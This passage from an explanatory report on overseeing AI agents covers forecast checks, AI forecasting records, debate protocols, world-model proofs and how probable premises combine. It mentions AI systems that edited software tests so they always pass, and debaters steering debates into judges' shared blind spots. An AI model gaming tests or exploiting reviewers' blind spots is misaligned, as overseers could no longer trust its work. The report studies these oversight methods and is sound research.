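The time needed to test forecasts adds to the problem. An agent that takes one action a week needs seven and a half years to make 390 forecasts. If the harm takes another ten years to appear, the last forecast can't be checked until seventeen and a half years after the agent starts. An overseer who wants to know about rare or distant harms will almost always have to decide without an adequate record of them.

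### Consistency among forecasts

While a forecast is open, the overseer can still compare it with the agent's other forecasts. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed such comparisons for models whose answers people cannot verify. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, built a larger set of checks, which includes these four (the failing forecasts are invented):

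| Check | What must hold | Forecasts that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | The chances of P and of not-P add up to 100% | 95% that lead stays low, 10% that it does not |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings of one question get the same answer | 5% that lead "exceeds" the limit, 8% that it "goes over" the limit |
| Consequence | If P implies Q, P is no more likely than Q | 6% that lead passes 30 parts per billion, 4% that it passes 15 |
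| And/or | The chances of P and of Q add up to those of "P or Q" and "P and Q" | 5% that a pump fails, 5% that a valve fails, 9% that at least one does, 3% that both do |

Even before the outcome is known, a failed consistency check proves that at least one of the forecasts is wrong. Sometimes it also proves that a better set of forecasts exists. For example, if an agent gives 60 percent to both an event and its opposite, its two squared errors will add up to 0.52 whatever happens, while 50 percent for each would give 0.50. The check does not show which of the two forecasts is further from the truth.

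Language models often fail such tests because their users ask each question separately. For example, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) write in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* that a model might assign a higher probability to a candidate winning by at least 5 percent of the vote than by at least 1 percent. They generated related questions for each of 1,587 real ones and used a forecaster built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to answer them. They then trained a smaller model to read each group of forecasts, with the reasoning behind them, and revise them jointly. This cut inconsistencies by 82 to 90 percent and improved the Brier score by 9.3 percent.

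Forecasts can pass the checks and still be inaccurate. An agent that assigns 1 percent to harm and 99 percent to no harm is consistent, and so is one that assigns 40 and 60 percent. When Yuan and colleagues asked a language model without special training to reconcile the forecasts, it removed every inconsistency they measured, but the Brier score became 4 percent worse. An overseer can use these checks to catch a careless agent, but not one whose picture of the world is coherent and wrong.

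### Comparison with other forecasters

The overseer can also compare the agent's forecast with other forecasts. If the agent estimates a 1 percent chance of harm and the price in a well-informed market implies 15 percent, at least one estimate is based on misjudged or incomplete evidence, and the overseer has a reason to ask more questions.

The price on a prediction market is hard to beat. ForecastBench, a public test of AI forecasting, gives its participants the market price for many of its questions. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, tested whether 527 entries had improved on the price they received. Of these, 442 were significantly worse than the price, and none was demonstrably better after a correction for the number of tests. ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 51.5 on its index without the price and 68.1 with it. Always answering 50 percent would score about 50. The models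 would have scored 70.9 by repeating the price unchanged.

So agreement may result from copying. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* notes that forecasts by the model GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its prompts. Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts, also describes a Financial Times test in which an AI system predicted US central bank decisions as well as the market did. According to its written explanation for one forecast, the system had relied heavily on market-based trackers. An overseer who counted the market and the AI as two opinions would have counted the same evidence twice.

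Tuning a prompt for agreement with human forecasters can make a model's forecasts less accurate. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a prompt that Metaculus tuned to bring a model's answers closer to those of the platform's users. The tuned prompt did bring them closer, but it scored 2.76 points per question on live questions, compared with 4.71 for the plain prompt.

No market exists for most proposals an agent might make. The overseer could ask several AI models instead, but models that learned from similar data may all miss the same fact. Similarly, a poll of water engineers in 2000 would probably have supported chloramine.

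### AI forecasters in 2026

AI forecasts are now about as accurate as those of very good human forecasters on the questions that researchers have been able to score. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is the main public comparison. It uses only questions whose answers nobody knows when the forecasters submit, so a model cannot have read the answers during training. It compares models with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments.

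In October 2025 the best model still trailed superforecasters, with a Brier score of 0.101 against their 0.081, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*. The institute, which runs ForecastBench, projected that models would catch up in late 2026. In July 2026 its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system came from the company Cassi AI. "Indistinguishable" means only that the data do not show a difference, and the institute says the results fit parity better than an AI lead.

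The human data in this comparison are weak. The superforecasters gave their answers once, in July 2024, and the institute uses statistics to compare them with AI systems that answered different questions later. Good Judgment objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and updated their forecasts little, whereas they normally discuss and revise them. Only 57 market questions from that round have resolved, by Dominus's count. The institute planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

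Results in direct competitions are similar. On 5 September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to people and bots, for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The winning bot's developer, Jeffrey Liang, estimated that he had spent under 150 hours on it. The human entrants were not necessarily the best in the world. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, compares such tournament successes to exhibition results.

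Metaculus also runs a stricter comparison, in which a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the best bots answer the same questions and the bots cannot see the professionals' answers. A negative score means that the bots did worse:

| Season | Bot team's average score | Significant win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
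| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

In spring 2026, the professionals did better on 64 percent of the 99 shared questions, but the average scores were close because the bots won many of their questions by larger margins. Wilson (2026) reports the summer result in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* and adds that four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

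### How far ahead the record reaches

These results cover forecasts over weeks or months. The questions in Metaculus's spring comparison resolved between January and May 2026, and the Metaculus Cup has a four-month horizon. A new entry joins ForecastBench's main leaderboard 50 days after submission. No model can have a genuine forecasting record longer than the time since its release, and developers replace models often.

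Researchers can extend the record by *backtesting*, or asking a model about past events as if they had not happened yet. But the model may have seen the outcomes in its training data, or may find them through a search engine that dates articles wrongly. *AI forecasting in 2026* is therefore skeptical of earlier claims, based on backtests, that models had matched superforecasters. Telling a model to ignore the outcomes does not solve the problem. A study the paper cites measured a 52 percent gap in Brier scores between models that had the relevant information but were told to ignore it and models that did not have it.

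Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic quoted in Hindustan Times, thinks human judgement still has an edge when forecasting years ahead, though competent AI forecasters have not existed long enough for a rigorous test. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes an AI system that gave a 7 percent chance that respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. Nobody will be able to score that forecast for more than a decade.

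There is also little evidence about how well AI systems answer the kind of question an overseer asks. Answering "What will happen to lead levels if we switch?" requires a *conditional* forecast. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions, about a year before Astral Codex Ten wrote about them, AI systems did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute thought that the systems had since improved but were still behind the best people. To measure this, the institute is using a computer game called Freeciv, where researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and see how each version turns out. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) is another test that uses a simulated world.

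Good forecasters can be wrong about the same subject repeatedly. According to Astral Codex Ten, the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave only a 5 percent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and in September OpenAI released its proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, the subject of one of those problems. These errors may all come from a single mistake about the speed of progress. If so, they count as one failure, but it would affect every forecast an agent makes about AI.

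### Knowledge with no steps to show

Good forecasters often cannot say exactly why they chose 7 percent and not 12. Barnes and Christiano worked from the hypothesis that there are broadly two ways to know something, by reasoning step by step from what one already knows or by generalising from many examples. Debate is a way of checking step-by-step reasoning, and someone who has learned from examples may have no steps to offer.

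Christiano has illustrated the difficulty with *unsupervised translation*, which is translation learned without any matched pairs of sentences. In his example, a model reads a vast amount of English and, separately, of a language that no human understands. It becomes fluent in both, so it may well be able to translate between them. If it translates a certain word as "harbour", its reason is that this meaning, together with the meanings it has assigned to all the other words, fits thousands of sentences better than any alternative.

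An overseer cannot check the reason for translating a word as "harbour" one sentence at a time. "The ships left the harbour" makes sense, but so does "the ships left the island", and a dishonest debater can defend "island" in any single sentence. Only the whole body of text favours one meaning over the other. There is no bilingual speaker to ask, and unlike a forecast, the translation may never be shown to be right or wrong.

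*Imitative generalisation*, which Christiano first called *learning the prior*, is a proposal for overseeing such knowledge. It tries to put what the model has learned into notes that people can read and use:

1. An AI system writes notes *z* about the patterns in the recorded data. For the unknown language, these would be a dictionary and a grammar.
2. People judge how plausible the notes are in themselves, and how probable each recorded outcome would be if the notes were right.
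3. The system searches for the notes with the highest total of ln *P*(*z*) + Σ ln *P*(*yᵢ* | *xᵢ*, *z*), where *xᵢ* is a recorded case and *yᵢ* is its outcome.
4. People use the winning notes to answer new questions, and a model learns to imitate their answers.

The first term in the total is the *prior*, which is how plausible the notes are before anyone consults the data. The sum measures how well the notes fit the data. Here people can read the rule before they apply it to new cases, whereas an ordinary trained model applies a learned rule that nobody sees.

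The lead in Washington's water shows why that could help. One set of notes might contain the rule "The city's pipes release little lead," and another the rule "Strong chlorine keeps the lead in the pipes." Both rules fit the low readings from the years of strong chlorine equally well, but they imply opposite forecasts for chloramine. A model trained on those readings could have learned either one. If its notes were written down, the overseer could see which rule the forecast relied on.

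The choice between the two explanations would then depend on the prior and on older data. Suppose people considered the first explanation nine times as plausible as the second. The reading of 18 parts per billion in 1992, before the aqueduct raised the chlorine, fits the second better. If such a reading had a 5 percent chance under the first explanation and a 50 percent chance under the second, the odds would move from 9 to 1 for the first to 10 to 9 for the second. These numbers are invented, but with odds this close, it would be sensible to test some pipes.

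However, the method works only if somebody writes down the right notes, and in 2000 few people would have thought of the second explanation. A model may also have learned more than readable notes can hold. A full account of a language or a city's water system could run to thousands of pages, and people would need AI help to judge it. If that help came through debate, the problem of flaws that neither side can find would return. Barnes and Christiano thought machine learning experiments or theoretical work would be a better way to study the question than more debates between people.

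### Trusting a record or inspecting an argument

An overseer without such notes has to rely on some mix of the agent's record and its stated reasons. The record can support a judgement that the agent cannot explain, since a forecaster can be right 98 times in 100 without being able to say why. The stated reasons concern the specific case, and the overseer can check some of them immediately. For the forecast about respiratory infections, the AI system cited a 2025 randomised trial in which germicidal ultraviolet light did not significantly reduce infections. Anyone can look up that trial, but finding it would not show that a forecast of 7 percent is better than one of 12 percent.

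There is some evidence that written reasons contain information that the forecasts alone lack. When Yuan and colleagues removed the reasoning from their method and kept only the forecasts, the improvement in the Brier score fell from 9.3 percent to 2.7 percent. Their model used the reasoning to correct forecasts, which is close to what an overseer would like to do, but the questions were short-term, like those in the rest of the record.

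The main objection to relying on the record is that success on short-term questions may not carry over to new kinds of questions. Tournament organisers choose questions that will resolve soon and have clear answers, and many have useful precedents. A proposal to do something for the first time has fewer precedents, and its worst effects may take years to appear. The drop in accuracy on conditional questions shows that even a small change in the form of a question can matter.

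The questions in Metaculus's tournaments range from elections and epidemics to space and law, which suggests that the bots have learned something general. This is a good reason to take an AI forecast seriously on an unfamiliar subject if the horizon is similar, but it gives little reason to trust a forecast for 2040. Inspecting the argument for a forecast can't safely replace a track record, because every stated reason for using chloramine could be true even if the argument never mentioned lead.

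An overseer can narrow the gap by asking for forecasts that can be checked early. An agent that expects lead to stay low for ten years should also be willing to forecast the first three months of samples. If that forecast turned out wrong, there would still be time to reverse the decision. A correct forecast would be less informative, because the long-term outcome could still be bad. In the heart drug trial, the extra beats disappeared as expected, but deaths rose.

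## Making the argument deductive by assuming an oracle or a world model

An agent's case for an action is hard to check because it relies on observations, causal claims and forecasts, but the agent can make all of these assumptions. The rest of the case is then a deduction that a checker can go through step by step, and the case would differ from a proof only in how much it assumes.

### Adding the premise that nothing interferes

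The simplest version adds one premise. The argument for going to the dock becomes:

1. The ferry is running.
2. If the ferry is running and nothing interferes, a traveller who goes to the dock will get across.
3. Nothing interferes.
4. So a traveller who goes to the dock will get across.

This argument is deductively valid. If the ferry turns out to be full, the third premise is false, and a critic can refute the argument by pointing to that line. The same addition would make any defeasible argument valid.

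Making the argument deductive leaves the amount of doubt unchanged, though. In the example of John Jones, 2 percent of patients had infections resistant to penicillin, and all the others recovered. If the doctor adds the premise "Jones does not have a resistant strain", Jones's recovery follows with certainty. But without a laboratory test that premise is only 98 percent probable, so the doctor should be as confident of the recovery as before.

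The new premise that "nothing interferes" can also be empty. If it means only that nothing will stop the traveller from getting across, nobody can confirm it without already knowing the conclusion. If it stands for a list of conditions, an overseer can check each one, but the list may be incomplete, which is the qualification problem again.

Once the argument is deductive, the overseer doesn't need to examine the inference any further and can put all their effort into checking one premise. Theoretical work on debate also separates the inference from the premises, but it replaces the one vague premise with many specific questions.

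### Human judgement as an oracle

The oracle in the transcript protocol answers yes-or-no questions and represents human judgement. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also let it represent other outside information, such as search results and camera or sensor readings. A measurement of by-products in Washington's water would therefore count as an oracle answer, as would a chemist's opinion on whether someone took the measurement properly.

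The agent's task is a program, which here means a set of instructions in ordinary language. Some of the instructions are to consult the oracle. Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the debaters predict how a person would answer each question. The judge asks a real person only when debater B disputes an entry in A's transcript, and then only about that entry.

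Their example is a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine improves learning in college students and asks for a *meta-analysis*, a study that combines the results of earlier ones. They name only the search for methodological flaws as a question for human judgement. The other answers in this table follow from their definitions:

| Instruction | Does it consult the oracle? |
|---|---|
| Search the literature for studies of caffeine and learning in college students | Yes, if a search engine supplies the results; no, if the whole literature is part of the input |
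| Leave out studies with clear methodological flaws | Yes, because a person has to judge each study |
| Keep only randomised trials that measure final exam performance after at least six weeks | Rarely, because the text of the study usually settles it |
| Combine the results with a random-effects model, which allows the true effect to differ between studies | No, this is a calculation |
| Look for the sources of those differences with meta-regression, a further statistical method | No, this is a calculation |

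Suppose the search finds 300 studies, and A leaves one out, claiming that a person would find a clear flaw in it. If B disagrees, a person reads that study and decides whether it has a clear flaw. Nobody has to read the other 299 or redo the statistics.

In a harder version, the researcher asks only whether caffeine improves learning. The AI system has to propose a plan, justify it and carry it out, and the program begins with an instruction to check that every step of the plan is clearly correct. This is much closer to justifying a real-world action, because the oracle now has to judge the plan as well. For example, a person might have to decide whether exam results are a good measure of learning.

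If A makes no mistakes, the result is the answer people would reach by carefully carrying out a plan they approve of. That answer may still be wrong about caffeine. If researchers published only the trials in which caffeine helped, an analysis that followed every instruction would overstate the benefit.

People may also be unable to answer the questions. Brown-Cohen and Irving consider the objection that some of an AI system's reasoning does not divide into steps a person can judge. They reply that human judgement and AI reasoning are both computations, so a translation of the AI's reasoning into such steps should exist, but they admit it may be far too long to produce. If a model has learned a rule of thumb from its training data, the version people can judge might be about as long as the data.

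To represent such rules, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* adds a second oracle for what the AI system has learned and lets the human oracle answer "I don't know". This makes obfuscated arguments possible again, because A can answer a long list of questions that people cannot judge and get one wrong. B might counter this by asking A similar questions to which B secretly knows the answer. In the factoring example, B could multiply two primes and ask a fresh copy of A about the product. But for some other problems, generating a question together with its answer is as hard as solving one.

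### Raters who disagree

Two careful people may disagree about whether a study has a clear flaw, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also describe a version in which the oracle's answers are random. Each question has some probability of a yes, which we can think of as the share of raters who would say yes, and A has to predict that probability. For example, A might predict that three quarters of raters would find a clear flaw in a certain study.

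1. A states the probability, 0.75.
2. Each debater supplies a random number between 0 and 1. A adds the two and drops the whole part, so 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3.
3. Since 0.3 is less than 0.75, A records a flaw and leaves the study out. If the result had been above 0.75, the study would have stayed in.
4. If B thinks that 0.75 is wrong, B stops the debate. The judge puts the question to many raters and rejects A's claim if their answers differ too much from the prediction.

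The second step prevents either debater from choosing the outcome. As long as one of the two numbers is random and independent of the other, the result is random too.

The accuracy the judge needs depends on how sensitive the analysis is to the oracle. A program is *K-Lipschitz* if a change of at most δ in every oracle probability changes the probability of the final answer by at most *K*δ. The number of oracle answers the judge needs grows with *K*² but not with the number of steps. If *K* grows in proportion to the number of steps, as it can in the worst case, debate does not reduce the judge's work.

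The number of answers the judge needs doesn't grow, but it can still be large. With *K* = 1, the published protocol allows A's prediction to be off by 1/600, and the judge needs 192 × 150² × ln 100 answers, or about 20 million, to settle one dispute. These constants were chosen to suit the proof, and smaller ones would probably work. But even an ordinary survey would need about 260,000 raters to estimate a share near 75 percent to within 1/600.

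The random version of the protocol can handle disagreement among raters, but not a mistake they share. If three quarters of raters would wrongly see a flaw in a sound study, the correct prediction is 0.75, and A wins by predicting it.

### Protocols that work with any oracle

A result about a checking protocol *relativises* if it remains true when everyone involved can consult the same oracle, whatever that oracle is. *How to Avoid Debate* cites the view of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team that results about interactive proofs must relativise to be relevant to AI safety. This is because a protocol can only use people's answers to questions, without access to the inner workings of their judgement.

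Some of the most powerful results in the field don't relativise. For example, a single prover can convince a weak checker of the answer to any problem in PSPACE, but the known method first turns logic into arithmetic. With 1 for true and 0 for false, "*x* and *y*" becomes *xy*, and "*x* or *y*" becomes 1 − (1 − *x*)(1 − *y*). The checker can then ask about values other than 0 and 1, such as *x* = 5 and *y* = 3, where "*x* and *y*" equals 15. These values have no logical meaning, but two different formulas of this kind disagree at almost all of them, so one random question will usually expose a false claim.

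Human judgement does not fit into this method. A person can judge a study that is randomised (*x* = 1) or one that is not (*x* = 0), but not a study for which "it is randomised" has the value 5.

Using two competing debaters avoids the difficulty. One side chooses values to make a statement true, the other chooses values to make it false, and the judge only has to ask about ordinary cases. *How to Avoid Debate* shows that one prover can also be enough if the final result would not change when a small fraction ε of the oracle's answers were wrong. In the most efficient version, the checker needs a number of answers proportional to 1/ε. This cannot work for every computation, because the checker has to verify all the answers when the result depends on each of them.

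A theorem that relativises holds for every oracle, whether the oracle is a panel of experts or a table of coin flips, so it can't assure an overseer that an answer is true. In the definitions of completeness and soundness, the "correct answer" is whatever the program would output with that oracle. Suppose an overseer in 2000 had used water engineers as the oracle and asked whether chloramine would raise the lead in Washington's water. If the engineers would have said no, the honest debater would have had to defend "no", even though chloramine did raise the lead.

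Li and colleagues show that treating judgement as a black box also limits how efficient a protocol can be. Their protocol matches this limit, so they conclude that further progress requires relaxing the black-box assumption. But they find it implausible that anyone could relax it by reading human judgement like a program's code.

### Mistakes that judges share

Irving compares debate to a much larger computation in which people answer every question in the argument tree. Debate is safe if the full computation would give a safe result, even with some disturbances, and if debate training leads to the same result. Systematic human bias can make the full computation unsafe, in which case better play by the debaters doesn't help. Irving gives the example of AI systems that do safety research, whose work people may judge too favorably because they like to believe that a new safety scheme will work.

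*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a 2025 post from the UK AI Security Institute, looks for a protocol that can tolerate some of these errors. It assumes that people are wrong about at most a fraction ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. One debater defends a claim, and the other acts as a critic, who may change the human answers to any chosen set of up to a fraction ε of the questions. If both have unlimited computing power, the defender can win exactly when some argument for the claim survives every such change.

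Suppose there are 10,000 equally common questions and ε is 1 percent, so the critic may overwrite 100 answers. If the case for an action relies on 20 questions, the critic can change all 20, and the defender loses even if every original answer was right. A reader commenting on the post raised a similar objection, using the example of whether a computer program ever stops. The rule protects the overseer from accepting shared mistakes, but it may also make the overseer reject many good proposals.

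The critic also needs a way to specify which answers to overwrite, since the full list would be too long to write down. The post suggests freezing a copy of the critic and asking it about each question as it comes up. The judge can try the copy on sample questions to check that it doesn't reject too many. However, the copy might have to work out a great deal in advance.

The value of ε also depends on which questions it refers to. People might be wrong about only 1 percent of the questions they normally meet, but if the debaters learn to steer every debate into that 1 percent, the judges will be wrong every time. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) gives a reason to expect this: optimisation leaves an AI system with the kinds of mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Researchers can observe which questions trained debaters produce, but they would still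 have to assume an error rate for those questions.

Another reader asked how anyone could measure ε when the right answers are unknown. A reply under the post suggested giving some of the questions to larger teams with more expertise and time. That would help with questions such as whether a study has a flaw, but much less with a forecast, because a larger team in 2000 could not have looked up the lead levels of 2001. The other suggestion was to raise ε until the system stops making progress on its task and then lower it slightly. This shows how much error the work can tolerate, but not how much error the judges make.

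Researchers have also used an analogy with physics to discuss shared mistakes. If the judges know only Newtonian physics, debate will produce Newtonian answers, even when the debaters know about relativity. A defender of debate can reply that long before physicists had a better theory, they knew the range of speeds and distances over which they had tested Newton's. A debater could therefore convince Newtonian judges that a question lies outside the tested range, and the system could answer "unknown". The overseer would miss some of what the AI systems know, which may be acceptable unless a competitor uses it.

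This is a good reply when the judges can tell which questions are outside the tested range. But the astronomers who looked for Vulcan thought that Newton's theory applied to Mercury as it did to the other planets. After Fairfax County's experience with chloramine, a judge in 2000 would have seen Washington as an untested case only by realising that the earlier treatment of its pipes mattered.

### Proofs about a model of the world

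An agent can write down its assumptions as a *world model* instead of relying on what judges believe. A world model is a mathematical description of how the agent's actions affect its surroundings. The agent also needs a *specification*, which defines what counts as safe. A program can then check a proof that the agent's plan meets the specification in the model. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls this kind of research "guaranteed safety by design".

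Suppose an agent controls the pump of a water tank that holds 100 cubic metres. The specification is that the tank never empties or overflows, and the model has three assumptions:

- The pump adds 30 cubic metres an hour when it is on.
- Customers take between 0 and 20 cubic metres an hour.
- Nothing else changes the level.

The agent proposes to check the level once an hour and run the pump for the next hour if the level is 60 or less. The tank starts with between 40 and 90 cubic metres.

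The proof has two cases. If the level is between 40 and 60, the pump runs, so the level rises by 10 to 30 and ends between 50 and 90. If the level is above 60, the pump is off, so the level falls by at most 20 and ends between 40 and 90. Either way, the level is again between 40 and 90 an hour later, so the same reasoning applies to every later hour.

Such a proof can be very useful because it covers every possible pattern of demand, which no amount of testing could. A proof checker's result also doesn't depend on how persuasive the agent is. The same model can be used for thousands of proposals, so it is worth testing that model carefully. Engineers can also use the assumptions to decide what to monitor. For example, if the proof assumes that customers never take more than 20 cubic metres in an hour, an alarm can hand control to a person when they do.

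The proof shows that the tank will not empty or overflow if the assumptions are true. Firefighters who drew 60 cubic metres an hour would empty it within two hours. If customers drew no water, for instance during an evacuation, a leaking valve that let in only 0.1 cubic metres an hour could make the tank overflow after about 100 hours. Neither event would mean that the proof contained a mistake. The third assumption is another form of "nothing interferes".

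If an overseer is 95 percent confident that the model will hold for the next year, the proof justifies at least 95 percent confidence that the tank will be safe that year. Any further confidence has to come from other evidence.

### Progress on world models

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a programme on such proofs. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme has a budget of £59 million and aims to use fleets of AI agents to model and verify critical systems, including physical systems under software control. In November 2025, ARIA (2025) explained that the programme had stopped selecting a team for a planned phase of machine learning research because it expected general AI models to acquire many of the necessary abilities soon anyway. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis v2* instead describes open-source tools for writing models, specifications and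 proofs.

One of the programme's current calls is for security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions". Software is easier to prove things about than a water system, because the definition of a programming language determines what each instruction should do, and a water system has no such definition. The proof about the software still assumes that the computer works properly and that the threat model includes the attacks that matter.

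For many other systems, nobody knows how to write an adequate model. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says that models with formal guarantees are challenging to construct. It also notes that a physicist can usually program a rocket-steering algorithm they have discovered, but not the image processing they use to recognise their own mother. If an agent's forecasts rely on knowledge that is similarly hard to write down, a readable model may leave out what made the forecasts accurate.

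*World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) examines the case where the model is a program. If the world follows exactly the same program, the agent's predictions contain no error. The paper acknowledges that this moves the gap between model and reality rather than removing it, since the specification and the agent's perception can still be wrong. For example, if the tank's level sensor stuck at 70, the agent would misperceive the level and never start the pump, even though it followed its rule correctly.

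An agent could also learn its model from experience. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents refine a predictive model as they act and build a simpler symbolic version to use in proofs. It cites work in which researchers could measure the error this simplification introduces. With such a measurement, if engineers knew that the level in the tank could drift by up to 0.1 cubic metres an hour, they could add a drain and prove the new design safe. But an error measured in normal operation may be a poor guide to what happens after an unusual action.

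### Evidence for the model

Accurate predictions are not enough to show that a world model is safe to use. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, points out that errors can enter through observations, memory, the predicted dynamics, the evaluation of plans, their execution or later feedback. An overseer would need evidence about each part of the tank's model and its use:

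| What has to be true | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| The pump and the customers behave as the model assumes | Measurements over a long period, including unusual days |
| The sensor shows the real level | Regular comparison with a second instrument |
| The specification covers everything people care about | A review by the people the system affects; no proof can supply this |
| Nothing else changes the level | A search for leaks, other users and other influences, with no fixed end |

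Records of normal operation are weak evidence about a new action because different causal models can fit the same records, as in the stabiliser example. The overseer needs trials of the action itself, or a good reason to think the mechanism will stay the same.

Errors in the model are more dangerous when an agent searches for good plans. If the model overrates one plan in a thousand, a plan chosen at random will probably be fine, but an agent that compares all thousand and picks the best may well pick the overrated one. A search can also find plans that meet the specification without doing what its writers intended. Li and colleagues mention AI systems that edited the tests for a piece of software so that they would always pass. A proof that the software passed those tests would have been correct, but it wouldn't have shown that the software worked.

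In Washington, a world model from 2000 would probably have used the standard theory of lead in pipes. A proof based on it might have shown that lead would stay below the action level as long as pH and alkalinity stayed within certain limits. Every line of that proof could have been correct, but the theory did not fit the mineral scale in the city's pipes.

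## Combining many premises that are only probable

The proof about the water tank relied on three assumptions. A case for a larger action may rely on dozens, and an overseer who is fairly sure of each one can still have good reason to doubt the conclusion.

### How doubt adds up

Suppose an agent's plan works only if 30 premises are all true, and each has a 98 percent chance of being true. If the premises are *independent*, meaning that learning whether some are true doesn't change the probability of the others, the chance that all 30 are true is 0.98³⁰, or about 55 percent.

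The overseer will rarely know that the premises are independent. Without that assumption, the chance that all thirty are true could be anything from 40 to 98 percent. It is lowest if no two premises can be false together, because the thirty 2 percent chances of being false then add up to 60 percent. It is highest if all the premises are false in exactly the same circumstances, for instance because they all rely on one sensor.

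The philosopher Ernest Adams worked out a general rule for such arguments. He called the probability that a claim is false its *uncertainty*. If premises *A*₁ to *A*ₙ deductively imply a conclusion *C*, then

P(not *C*) ≤ P(not *A*₁) + P(not *A*₂) + … + P(not *A*ₙ).

In words, the conclusion's uncertainty is at most the sum of the premises' uncertainties. This is because the argument is valid, so *C* can be false only if at least one premise is false, and the chance that at least one of several things happens is never greater than the sum of their chances. The conclusion's uncertainty may be lower than this sum, because the conclusion could be true for reasons the argument doesn't mention.

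Adams's bound, which adds up the uncertainties of the premises, is reassuring for short arguments. If four premises are each 99 percent probable, the conclusion is at least 96 percent probable. But with 50 premises at 98 percent, the uncertainties add up to 100 percent, so the bound no longer sets a minimum for the conclusion's probability. An overseer who wants to be 95 percent sure of a conclusion that needs 30 premises has to be about 99.83 percent sure of each, and assuming the premises are independent barely lowers that figure. Few people can tell 99.83 percent from 99.6 percent by judgement, and learning the difference from a track record takes thousands of resolved forecasts.

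### The preface paradox

In 1965 the logician David Makinson described the *preface paradox*. An author has checked every statement in a book and believes each one, but apologises in the preface for the errors that surely remain. The author therefore also believes that at least one of the statements is false. These beliefs cannot all be true, but each seems reasonable.

If the book contains 300 independent statements and each is 99 percent probable, the author should expect about three mistakes, and the chance that there are none is about 5 percent. These probabilities are consistent. The puzzle comes from the rule that anyone who accepts each of several claims should also accept that they are all true. Some philosophers reject this rule, and others keep it but deny that a high probability is enough for accepting a claim.

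An overseer who approves premises one at a time can approve a plan that will probably fail. Suppose the overseer accepts any premise that is at least 95 percent probable and then treats it as true. A plan that depends on 30 independent premises, each exactly 95 percent probable, would pass every check but have only about a 21 percent chance of success.

A plan can also fail without anyone having misjudged a premise. If the plan with 30 premises at 98 percent fails, investigators may find that the seventeenth premise was false. But one in fifty premises correctly rated at 98 percent is false, so the rating may have been right. If so, a critic who had called it too high would have been wrong. In the sum of odd numbers, by contrast, the fifth column was wrong when the claimant wrote it down, and anyone could have shown this at the time.

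The critic can still object if the agent overstates its conclusion, for example by calling the plan 98 percent likely to work because each premise is 98 percent likely. The critic can point to the step where the agent combined the probabilities wrongly. If the agent says 55 percent, there may be no step to correct. Both sides could agree on every premise and on the conclusion, and the overseer would still have to decide whether 55 percent is good enough.

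### A debate about probabilities

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras designed a form of debate in which the critic states probabilities and doesn't have to find a false step. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* calls the two debaters the *prover*, who defends an answer, and the *estimator*, who judges how likely each part of the argument is. It works as follows:

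1. The prover answers the main question yes or no, and the estimator states the probability that the right answer is yes.
2. The prover says whether that probability is too low, too high or about right. The prover also splits the main claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a probability for each subclaim, which may depend on the answers to the earlier ones.
4. These new probabilities imply a probability for the main claim. If it differs from the estimator's first figure in the direction the prover named, the prover wins points in proportion to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, the prover loses points.
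5. The prover picks one subclaim, says whether the estimator rated it too low or too high, and the two debaters split it in the same way.
6. In the last round, the judge rules on the remaining subclaim. The prover wins or loses points in proportion to the gap between the ruling and the estimator's probability.

The prover also receives a small payment at the start, which is larger the more the estimator's first probability agrees with the prover's answer. The estimator loses whatever the prover wins, and the stakes grow by a fixed factor each round.

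Take the claim that chloramine will reduce the by-products in a city's water. The prover says yes and cites five studies. Both sides agree that the claim is true if most of the five are sound and found a reduction, and in fact all five are and did. The stakes are 1 point for the first payment, 10 for the comparison and 100 for the judge's ruling. The prover says "too low" whenever the estimator's figure is below the truth. On average, the prover receives:

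| What the estimator does | Main claim | Each study | First payment | Comparison | Ruling | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the truth | 100% | 100% | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Lies at first, then tells the truth | 16% | 100% | 0.16 | 8.4 | 0 | 8.6 |
| Lies throughout | 16% | 30% | 0.16 | 0 | 70 | 70.2 |

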